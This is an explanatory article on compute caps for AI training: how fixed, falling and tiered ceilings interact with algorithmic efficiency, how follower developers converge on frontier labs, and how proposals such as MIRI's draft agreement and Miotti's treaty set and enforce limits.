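# Staged, tiered and falling compute caps, and how they stop followers converging on frontier AI developers

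## What a compute cap is, and who leads and who follows

A compute cap is a rule that forbids anyone to train an artificial intelligence (AI) system with more than a set amount of computation. Researchers have proposed caps to slow or halt the development of the most capable AI, largely because big training runs need thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can find and count. The simplest cap is a fixed number. Leading companies stop when they reach it, the companies behind them continue until they reach it too, and better methods make each new model trained under the cap more capable than the one before. Other designs try to deal with this by lowering the cap over time, raising it in agreed steps, setting different caps for different countries or developers, or tying the cap to the strongest model of the day.

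### Counting operations

A developer trains a model by repeatedly feeding it data, checking its output and slightly adjusting its parameters (the numbers that store what it has learned). *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. A chip's speed has a similar unit, FLOP per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, compares compute to the distance a car has driven, which makes FLOP per second the car's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) uses the example of the Nvidia A100, an AI chip that can do 312 trillion operations a second. One A100 running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

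Numbers of that size are usually written as powers of ten. 10²⁴ is a 1 followed by 24 zeros, and each increase of one in the exponent is an *order of magnitude*, a factor of ten. So 10²⁶ is a hundred times as large as 10²⁴, even though the two look similar on the page.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Its *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. It also estimates that a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs around a million dollars and would take sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips two years, running non-stop.

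Leading AI companies usually keep their training compute figures secret. Anthropic made an exception in December 2026, when it disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some record-setting ones, with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. The largest models may have used more. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, uses a guess of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Fable 5.0. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the training compute of the most compute-intensive models grows about fivefold a year.

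A cap must specify which training it counts. Developers first *pre-train* a model on a large body of text, then improve it with further training, such as fine-tuning on chosen examples or reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards success. The European Union's AI Act counts the compute used in both stages. Heim and Koessler preferred to count only pre-training, because fine-tuning at the time usually added about 1 per cent to the total, and 14 per cent in the largest case they knew. That advice is outdated, because developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning. Even when they gave it, Heim and Koessler cited estimates that later training could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. A cap on pre-training alone would leave a large gap, which is presumably why MIRI's draft agreement has a separate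 limit for later training.

### Thresholds and caps

Laws that mention training compute mostly use it as a *threshold*, a level that triggers duties but prohibits nothing. Under the AI Act, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A developer that does all this may still train at 10²⁶ or 10²⁷ FLOP. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ until President Trump revoked it. Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point for regulation when it backed California's frontier AI law, SB 53, but since June 2026 it has urged regulators to lower the threshold to 10²⁵, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The lower threshold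 would bring more models under supervision but would not stop anyone from building them.

A *cap*, or ceiling, does stop them. MIRI's draft agreement contains both devices side by side: it prohibits training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and between 10²² and 10²⁴ a developer must declare the run, get approval in advance and accept monitoring. (MIRI calls both numbers thresholds, a common usage and a confusing one. Here "cap" and "ceiling" always mean a prohibition.)

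The difference between a threshold and a cap matters most when the number is wrong. A threshold that is too low creates some extra paperwork for developers and takes up some of regulators' time. A cap that is too low forbids useful and harmless models, and one that is too high permits what it was meant to prevent. Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds, but only as a first filter. They would use compute to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, then rely mostly on evaluations of each model to settle what its developer has to do. They would allow precautionary measures based on compute as long as regulators can lift them later. A cap relies on compute much more heavily, because the operation count determines whether a model may exist at all.

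### Why anyone would cap compute and not capability

MIRI concedes that limits on capability itself would be better than limits on compute. But developers learn what a model can do only after training it, and by then a dangerous model already exists and may be impossible to contain. They can work out the compute of a run before it starts, from the number of chips, their speed and the weeks booked. A developer could also easily cross a capability limit by accident, but wouldn't use a hundred million dollars' worth of computation without meaning to.

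Compute limits are also easier to enforce because outsiders such as cloud providers can verify how much compute a customer used without learning how the customer's model works. A developer who cuts compute to slip under a limit also gets a weaker model if its methods stay the same, which partly defeats the purpose of cheating.

Compute caps rely on a loose link between compute and capability. Researchers have found *scaling laws*, under which a model's prediction error falls smoothly as its training compute grows, but practical skills appear less smoothly. Early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored close to zero on addition, subtraction and multiplication, and performance rose well above chance only at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers argue that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring and that the underlying improvement is gradual. *The role of compute thresholds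 for AI governance* acknowledges that this may be true but argues that all-or-nothing scoring is often appropriate, as in arithmetic, where an answer is either right or wrong.

Nobody can tell from a FLOP count which abilities models trained below it will have. MIRI acknowledges that it does not know how much compute a dangerous system would take, so it sets its cap below existing models that it does not consider dangerous in the relevant sense. This is a coherent way to act under ignorance, but it restricts far more than necessary if the danger begins at much higher levels of compute.

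### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

The looser part of the link is that it moves. Developers keep finding better model designs, better data and better training recipes, so a given amount of compute buys more capability each year. That is *algorithmic efficiency*. To express its effect in one number, people speak of *effective compute*: the actual training compute, multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some reference date. If efficiency improves by a constant factor each year, then

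E(t) = C × rᵗ

where C is the actual compute in FLOP, r is the yearly improvement factor, t is the number of years since the reference date and E(t) is the effective compute. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP two years after the reference date, with r = 3, has an effective compute of 9 × 10²⁵. It should produce about as capable a model as nine times the compute would have produced with the old methods.

| Years after the reference date | Effective compute of a 10²⁵ FLOP run, r = 3 | The same run, r = 6 |
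|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10²⁵ | 1 × 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁵ | 6 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 × 10²⁶ |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 2.2 × 10²⁷ |

At the slower rate, a fixed amount of compute becomes ten times as effective in about 25 months, and at the faster rate in about 15. By the same formula, a capability that once took C now takes C divided by rᵗ. For example, Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that methods that have appeared since cut the compute needed by a factor of three. If so, a developer with those methods could match it with 10²⁶ FLOP.

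The two values of r in the table come from two studies. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) converts that to a factor of 2.83 a year, which most people round to three. The newer estimate, a factor of about six a year, comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025).

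Within a year or so of a benchmark's release, every good AI model gets nearly full marks on this kind of standard test, so old and new models have no informative test in common. To compare them, Ho and colleagues fitted a single scale to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Each model has a number for capability and each benchmark a number for difficulty, and a model should score 50 per cent on a benchmark when the two are equal. With this scale, they could estimate how much less compute a later model needs to reach the same capability. They describe their efficiency estimates as higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

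Neither figure is very reliable as a constant. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, collects estimates from 3 to 60 times a year, so both 3 and 6 are toward the slow end of that range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6 times a year.

A deeper worry about the formula is that r may depend on C. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* traces most of the efficiency gain between 2017 and 2023 to two changes, the switch to the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and amount of data. Both give larger gains in larger runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a design that saves a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. If much of past progress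 was like this, a compute cap would also hold back some of the efficiency gains, and the table overstates progress under a low cap.

However, IT之家 reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks progress may speed up even without much larger training runs, as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms. Three and six are best treated as round numbers for comparing designs, and the real rate is quite possibly higher.

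Heim and Koessler agree that effective compute tracks risk better than the raw count does, but it is much harder to measure, because an inspector would need to know how good a developer's secret methods are. Rule-makers therefore write limits in plain FLOP, and these limits weaken as efficiency improves.

### Who is ahead in late 2026, and by how much

The *frontier* is the set of most capable models in existence, released or not, and the *leaders* are the developers who build them. In late 2026 the leaders are three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and they are close in capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index is a regularly updated version of the scale that Ho and colleagues built. In October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on it, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was nearer to the top than any Gemini had been since February (Mantell and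 Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

*Followers* are developers behind the frontier who are trying to catch up. Many of them publish *open-weight* models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The newest measurement of how far these models trail is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which takes an open-weight model's score on a common index and counts the days since a publicly available proprietary model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, had 323 and was 177 days behind.

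The figure depends on the date and on the skill measured. Kimi was 64 days behind when its parameters became public on 4 November, and the gap widens by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. In cybersecurity, Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, trails by six to seven months. A Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models in general four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The gap may also grow. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes of up to nine months, with American export controls on chips among the causes. All these measurements compare released models, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private,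 which would make the true gap longer.

These lags can be roughly converted into compute. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year and efficiency improves three- to sixfold, effective compute at the frontier grows 15- to 30-fold a year. A lag of 93 days then corresponds to a factor of about two, and a lag of 177 days to a factor of four or five. The factors are smaller if leaders' training runs have grown more slowly, which Anthropic's disclosure makes plausible. Either way, the closest followers are less than a factor of ten behind the leaders, while the usual proposals and laws set their thresholds in steps of ten. Several followers could reach a cap set at the leaders' current level by next summer, so a cap that stops the leaders also has to address the developers behind them.

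## Why developers bunch together beneath a fixed ceiling

Followers stay behind mainly because leaders keep increasing their training compute. If a leader and a follower both multiply their compute by four each year, the follower ends the year as many months behind as it began. Once the leader reaches a fixed ceiling, its next model can use no more compute than the last, while the follower's runs keep growing until they reach the ceiling too. This can happen even if every developer obeys the cap.

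Meanwhile, developers keep improving their algorithms, since the ceiling limits only the number of operations they can use. Many of the new methods spread through papers and openly published models, so followers benefit too. Developers end up close together in capability, and their shared level keeps rising.

### A worked example

Suppose the ceiling is 10²⁶ FLOP and one leader is already training at it. Two followers are behind, one with runs of 10²⁵ and the other with runs of 10²⁴, and each multiplies its largest run by four every year. The time a follower needs to reach the ceiling is

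t = log(ceiling ÷ current compute) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

At fourfold growth a year, the nearer follower needs log 10 ÷ log 4, or about 1.7 years, to grow tenfold. The farther one has to grow a hundredfold, which takes twice as long, about 3.3 years.

| Years since the ceiling took effect | Leader's run | Nearer follower's run | Farther follower's run | Effective compute of 10²⁶ FLOP, efficiency 3× a year | The same, 6× a year |
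|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ | 1 × 10²⁶ | 1 × 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 10²⁶ | 4 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²⁶ | 6 × 10²⁶ |
| 1.7 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ | 6.2 × 10²⁶ | 2.0 × 10²⁷ |
| 3.3 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 3.8 × 10²⁷ | 3.8 × 10²⁸ |

By the time the farther follower reaches the ceiling, a run at that ceiling has about 38 times its original effective compute if efficiency triples each year, and about 380 times if efficiency grows sixfold each year.

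Fourfold annual growth is plausible, though the best evidence for it comes from the leading companies. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts OpenAI's growth at threefold a year. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Followers may not be able to raise that much money, but there are plenty of chips outside the leading companies. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta together probably used less than half. If export controls or a lack of money limited followers to doubling their compute each year, they would need 3.3 and 6.6 years.

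A rich enough follower could also reach the limit in one step. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines a state outside an agreement falling well behind, then buying enough chips for one training run at the limit. That would put it on "roughly equal footing" with the leading members. Finke notes that the fastest a frontier data centre has been built so far is around four months, and recommends requiring members to give four months' notice before withdrawing, so that they could still leave in time to stay ahead.

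### The gap closes and the whole group rises

The example combines two effects. The gap closes because the leader's compute stays fixed while the followers' compute grows. This would happen even without better algorithms, and all three developers would be level after 3.3 years. All three developers also become more capable as algorithms improve, which would happen even if they had all started at the ceiling and continues for as long as the improvements do.

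*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) similarly divides the consequences of better algorithms in two. The *performance effect* is that a fixed amount of compute produces a better model, and the *access effect* is that a given level of performance takes less compute, so developers with smaller budgets can afford it. In the paper's illustration, which has no cap, a large investor gains a capability before a developer with a moderate budget does. By the time the second developer gains it, the large investor has something much better because it still spends more. A ceiling removes that advantage because the large investor may no longer spend its extra money on a bigger training run.

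Because of the access effect, followers matter well before they reach the ceiling. The farther follower's compute grows fourfold a year and its methods improve at least threefold, so its effective compute grows at least twelvefold a year. At that minimum rate, it matches the leader's original model after about 1.9 years, while its own training runs are still far below 10²⁶. If its methods improve sixfold a year, it takes less than a year and a half. The nearer follower takes nine to eleven months at these rates.

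This is a problem for anyone who chose 10²⁶ because they thought models trained with that much compute were as dangerous as the world could tolerate. The leader passes that level of capability as soon as it improves its methods, and both followers pass it within two years. Finke likewise says that AI development would continue even under a compute limit below what developers commonly use, because data and algorithms would keep improving.

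### Whether the gap really closes

Equal compute gives equal capability only if everyone has the same methods, as the example assumed. Suppose instead that the leader keeps its methods secret and improves its efficiency sixfold a year, while the followers manage threefold. The leader's advantage in methods then doubles every year. When the nearer follower reaches the ceiling after 1.7 years, it has as much compute as the leader, but the leader's better methods still put it ahead by a factor of about three in effective compute. After 3.3 years the leader is ahead by a factor of ten, as it was at the start.

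A leader would have the means to do this, because its stock of chips can keep growing under the ceiling, and the chips it isn't allowed to use for a bigger run are available for experiments. How much that helps depends on how much compute it takes to find good ideas. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 pre-training improvements used in two prominent open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used in the original paper's experiments for each one.

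About half of the 36 algorithmic improvements would still have been possible if researchers had been limited to the compute that trained GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, or to eight H100 chips. Nine of them took almost no compute. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. A ceiling of 10²⁶ on single training runs is much looser than those limits, so it should slow progress even less.

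The same catalogue suggests that methods spread between developers. DeepSeek developed five of the 17 improvements Barnett listed for DeepSeek-V3, and the other twelve came from elsewhere. But Barnett could only count published methods, so the list leaves out the trade secrets of companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, which are what would keep a leader ahead. Experiments are also using more compute. Excluding improvements that needed almost none, the amount used grew about 2.5-fold a year, and on that trend the median reaches 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028. This growth favours developers with a lot of chips.

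The group might also rise more slowly than the table suggests, because some of the gains from better methods depend on runs getting larger. Davidson illustrates this, again with invented numbers. A company trains its 2026 model with three times the compute of its 2025 model and finds that its methods have become about three times as efficient. Had it tested the new methods at the 2025 scale, it would have found a factor of 2.5. The lower figure applies to a leader stuck at a ceiling, and over 3.3 years it compounds to a factor of 21 instead of 38. Davidson, who is writing about whether AI could speed up its own development and not about caps, guesses that the real effect is small.

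The rise of the group is therefore a safer prediction than the closing of the gap, which depends on how well leaders keep their methods secret. A ceiling gives them more reason to do so, because better methods are then the main advantage they can still build.

### The ceilings people have proposed

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) sets out an early and very explicit proposal for a global ceiling, a draft treaty that Andrea Miotti worked on with Akash Wasil. Above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10²⁴ FLOP, which is a ceiling in the terms used here, states would prohibit the development, transfer, possession and use of AI systems, whether civilian or military. Above a lower "Danger Threshold" of 10²¹ FLOP, they would regulate developers, for instance by requiring information security, risk assessments and outside audits. A companion paper, *Taking control*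 (2023), proposed that the United States and the United Kingdom start with national caps and seek a treaty afterwards.

The draft states that dangerous systems will take less compute as algorithms improve, and its summary adds that the numbers will have to come down. But it leaves any reduction to later decisions. The member states would review the ceiling in Geneva after one year and at least once a year after that, and a future international agency would take over adjusting it. The draft contains no formula or default reduction, so if the members could not agree on a new number, the old one would stand. If the treaty had come into force at the end of 2023 and its members had not agreed on any revision, a run of 10²⁴ would by now have the effective compute that 2.7 × 10²⁵ had then, or 2.2 × 10²⁶ at the faster rate of improvement.

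Later proposals have not settled on a number for the ceiling. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examined eight proposals for enforcing international AI agreements and found four that named one.

| Proposal | Ceiling on training compute (FLOP) | Monitoring or licensing starts at (FLOP) | Ceiling on processing speed (FLOP per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 (MIRI's draft agreement) | 10²⁴ | 10²² | none |
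| Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025 | 10²⁵ | none given | none |
| Miotti and colleagues, 2025 | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁹ |
| Aguirre, 2025 | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁰ |

The second row is somewhat uncertain. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) mentions 10²⁵ as an example of an initial ceiling that would trigger "higher scrutiny" when a developer crosses it, which makes it a threshold in the sense used here. Koopmanschap worked on both papers, so the stricter reading in the table may be the one intended in the earlier paper. Al Ramiah and colleagues also say that new methods would soon make any fixed number outdated.

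How soon developers would bunch together depends on the height of the ceiling. The lowest and highest ceilings differ by a factor of a thousand, which is about five years of growth at fourfold a year. A run of 10²⁴ costs about a million dollars by MIRI's estimate, and models that anyone can download, such as DeepSeek-R1, have already used more compute than that. Many companies and universities could therefore afford to train at that limit from the first day, without a long period of catching up. A ceiling of 10²⁵ would also be crowded before long. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast between 103 and 306 models above that level by the end of 2028. At 10²⁷ the crowding would come later, after the leaders had spent some time growing towards the ceiling themselves.

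Miotti's own proposed ceiling rose a thousandfold between the two proposals, although the treaty draft had predicted that it would need to fall. But the 2025 version relies less on the ceiling, because it puts everything between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ under a licensing regime.

The two proposals for 10²⁷ also differ more than they appear to, because they set different speed limits. The plan from Miotti and colleagues limits hardware to 10¹⁹ operations a second, and at that rate 10²⁷ operations take more than three years. If the limit covers all the hardware in a training run, a four-month run could reach only about 10²⁶. Aguirre's speed limit is ten times higher and would allow the full 10²⁷ in four months.

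### What Anthropic's disclosure means for the high ceilings

Until this month, outsiders had to guess whether a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP would constrain anyone. Then Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of this year's Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many considerably less. The post is mainly a reply to an OpenAI proposal to base limits on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any further training. According to backslashN, Anthropic later clarified that the 10²⁶ figure includes reinforcement learning, so the count does not omit a large second stage of training.

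Anthropic had earlier told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, but that future models would be much bigger (Mollick, quoted in Willison, 2025). Almost two years later, most of Anthropic's new models were still below 10²⁶ FLOP. Kaplan attributes this to rapid algorithmic progress, according to Radar Digital.

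A ceiling of 10²⁷ would therefore not have bound these models, each of which used less than a tenth of that amount. A developer now at 10²⁶ whose runs grow fourfold a year would take 1.7 years to reach the ceiling. Better methods would make its compute 6 to 20 times as effective in the meantime, so its effective compute would rise 60- to 200-fold before it reached the ceiling. Until then, the main constraint would be the licensing that Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre want from 10²⁵ upwards.

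"Most" allows exceptions, and the exceptions are probably the strongest models. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in reply to backslashN that the statement is consistent with larger runs for Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, and probably for Claude Opus 5.5. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶, well below 10²⁷, but that the next, bigger model, whose pre-training Anthropic has delayed until January 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷. If that is right, the high ceilings would not have constrained anything Anthropic released this year but would constrain its next large run.

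The commentators disagreed more about what the disclosure means for international agreements. backslashN called it "really bad news" for most proposals that rely on verifying compute, such as Plan A, a proposed international slowdown. Plan A would make advances in algorithms public, on the assumption that inspectors would be watching every cluster of chips large enough to exploit them. If strong models take less compute than Plan A's designers thought, smaller, unwatched clusters could exploit those advances too. backslashN thought this might be possible soon or already, but hoped to have misunderstood.

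Nesov answered that it depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. Nesov estimates that matching Fable 5.0 takes about 10²⁶ FLOP even with this year's better methods, and that matching Fable 5.2 takes more. A third commentator, 2001zhaozhao, thought covert projects would be easier than Plan A assumed, because frontier models take less compute than people had believed and better algorithms seem easier to find. 2001zhaozhao concluded that a pause could not last as long.

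The size of the clusters gives some support to those who are worried. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites reliably detect unconcealed data centres down to about 10,000 H100 chips, and that detection gets much harder below that size. They cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Ten thousand H100s at full speed perform 10²⁶ operations in about four months, and a real run, which never reaches full speed, might take most of a year. The same chips would need more than three years for 10²⁷. If Nesov's guess is right, a cluster just large enough for satellites to detect reliably could already produce a model at the level of Fable 5.0, provided its operator had Anthropic's latest methods.

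## Caps that fall over time

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), a co-founder of MIRI, proposed a falling cap in *Pausing AI developments isn't enough*, an essay for *Time*. He wanted governments to put a ceiling on the compute anyone may use for training, and to "move it downward over the coming years to compensate for more efficient training algorithms". The essay responded to an open letter from early 2023 that asked AI companies to pause their largest training runs for six months. Yudkowsky thought six months was far too short, and that making superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty years.

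The ceiling would apply worldwide and indefinitely, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Yudkowsky considered exempting AI that only solves problems in biology, but was willing to drop the exemption if it caused complications. Governments would also track every GPU (the type of chip that does most AI training) sold and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. On the Effective Altruism Forum, readers argued mainly about the airstrikes and about whether such an extreme demand would put people off. They said little about the falling ceiling, although it is the part of the plan that deals with better algorithms. Yudkowsky didn't say where the ceiling should start or how fast it should fall.

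### How fast a cap has to fall

If efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, regulators can hold effective compute constant by dividing the starting cap, C₀, by the same factor every year:

C(t) = C₀ / rᵗ

| Years after the start | Cap if efficiency triples each year | Cap if efficiency grows sixfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10²⁴ | 1 × 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 1.7 × 10²³ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10²² |
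| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 4.6 × 10²¹ |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 7.7 × 10²⁰ |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 1.3 × 10²⁰ |

The cap is due to fall a hundredfold, from 10²⁴ to 10²², after log 100 ÷ log r years. That is 4.2 years at the slower rate and 2.6 years at the faster one.

A falling cap lets followers catch up sooner than a fixed cap does. In the earlier example, the farther follower needed 3.3 years to catch up with a leader held at 10²⁶ FLOP. If the cap falls threefold a year, the follower catches up in only 1.9 years, because the cap falls while the follower's compute grows. The two meet at the capability the leader had at the start and rise no further, whereas under the fixed cap they would have met with 38 times as much effective compute.

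The formula lowers the cap continuously, but governments change rules at intervals. If they cut the cap to the correct level once a year, effective compute still rises three- or sixfold before the next cut. With quarterly cuts, it rises only 1.3- or 1.6-fold. Regulators could also cut in advance, setting each year's cap at the level needed by the end of that year. This keeps effective compute from exceeding the target, but developers then start each year with a third or a sixth of the compute that the target would allow.

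A bigger problem is that nobody knows r. If the schedule assumes a threefold yearly gain and the real gain is sixfold, effective compute at the cap doubles every year and is 32 times too high after five years. If the real gain is 60-fold, the top of the range in *The Closing Window*, effective compute at the cap grows twentyfold every year. If regulators overestimate r, the cap falls too fast and forbids weaker and weaker models that are presumably harmless.

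Algorithmic progress also comes in jumps. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A cap that fell at the average rate would have been about two years behind after that one invention.

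### What the MIRI agreement prohibits

The paper by Scher and colleagues at MIRI contains the full text of the institute's draft agreement, which has fifteen articles. The United States and China would lead the countries that sign it.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Free, with no report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with advance approval and monitoring |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
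| Any training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

Before training in the monitored band, a developer must submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre must both approve the run in writing. The developer may use only techniques from an approved list. During the run, the agreement's technical body can ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if the model's abilities look worrying. It can also exempt activities it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, even above 10²⁴.

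Developers could not lower their count by changing the number format their chips use, because inspectors would convert the operations to a standard 16-bit format and use either the converted count or the actual count, whichever is higher.

Scher and colleagues' agreement lets the technical body change the limits, subject to an American or Chinese veto, rather than setting a schedule of cuts. The body would decide when to change them partly by testing models trained in the monitored band to see how much capability a given amount of compute now produces. It therefore doesn't have to guess r in advance, but the cuts come only after someone has trained the better models.

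MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) and the conference version of Scher and colleagues' paper (July 2026) kept the same numbers as the November 2025 draft. By the usual estimates of algorithmic progress, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP has become three to six times as effective since that draft appeared.

MIRI calls the 10²⁴ cap a gamble that this much compute, with the methods available when the agreement starts, is not enough to train a superintelligence. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard. It also thought the best models of 2025 might already be close to some dangerous abilities, such as doing AI research on their own.

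The cap was also supposed to leave room for better algorithms, because MIRI expected the agreement to take effect one to two years after publication. That margin was small from the start. DeepSeek-V3, which Scher and colleagues describe as near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. After one year of threefold algorithmic progress, a developer can match it with 10²⁴ FLOP, and more than a year has now passed.

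MIRI chose 10²² as the start of monitoring because hobbyists wouldn't reach it by accident and models of that size have so far seemed harmless. A separate limit of 10²³ applies to further training of models that predate the agreement. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ as of mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them. No government can stop people from using those, but modifying one substantially takes enough chips for inspectors to notice. If methods for further training keep improving, this limit would have to fall as well.

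Existing models remain legal, so under a cap this low, unlike one at the frontier, leaders would keep their strong models while followers couldn't legally train comparable ones. If regulators also lowered the cap as fast as methods improved, the gap would stay the same instead of closing. Followers could still use the best open-weight model published before the agreement started, so they would be no further behind the frontier than that model is.

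### Restricting research so that the cap need not fall

Yudkowsky's cap would fall as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues would rather stop most of that improvement, because they want a halt that could last decades, and over that long a falling cap would become absurdly low. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a cap that started at 10²⁴ FLOP would fall to about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP after twenty years, which a single A100 chip performs in roughly a second.

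Even partial success at slowing research would let the cap fall much more slowly. If restrictions reduced the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency from threefold to 1.5-fold, the cap would have to fall a hundredfold over 11 years instead of 4.2. At a gain of 10 per cent a year, the same reduction would take 48 years.

The agreement would therefore restrict research into training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict work on better AI chips and on *distributed training*, which splits one training run between computers in different places. A division of the technical body would classify this research as either controlled, meaning governments monitor it, or prohibited. Nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery or weather models, would remain unrestricted.

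Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". Their precedent is the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it. To check compliance, inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and be stationed inside high-risk organisations. This looks feasible for the leading companies, which by the paper's estimate employ around 5,000 technical staff, but much harder for the roughly 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences. Scher and colleagues also concede that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could work on a new approach unnoticed.

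It matters a lot whether a compute cap would slow research without these controls. The best evidence is Barnett's study of 36 training improvements, about half of which used little enough compute to fit under very tight caps. For each improvement, Barnett counted the compute used to train every model in the original paper, including the comparison runs. The transformer's inventors, for example, used one machine with eight chips and about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one A100 at full speed could do in a day and a half.

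The full list shows how little the MIRI limits would have interfered:

| Cap on the compute for one research project | Improvements still possible, of 36 |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 36 |
| 10²³ FLOP | 29 |
| 10²² FLOP | 24 |
| 10²¹ FLOP | 18 |

The one that used the most compute, a method for predicting several words at once, took less than 4 × 10²³. A cap that started at 10²⁴ and fell threefold a year would take more than six years to reach 10²¹, and even then half of the list would fit under it. In practice the cap would restrict even less, because it applies to each training run, while Barnett's totals combine all the runs in a paper.

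So regulators would have to keep lowering the cap, at least for many years, because researchers would keep finding algorithmic improvements with the compute still allowed. Barnett therefore recommends combining caps with legal restrictions on research.

Barnett's figures may understate the compute that research needs, because they leave out failed experiments and most of the later checks that a method still helps in large models. But researchers who had plenty of compute had no reason to save it, and under a cap they would run smaller experiments and give up on bad ideas sooner.

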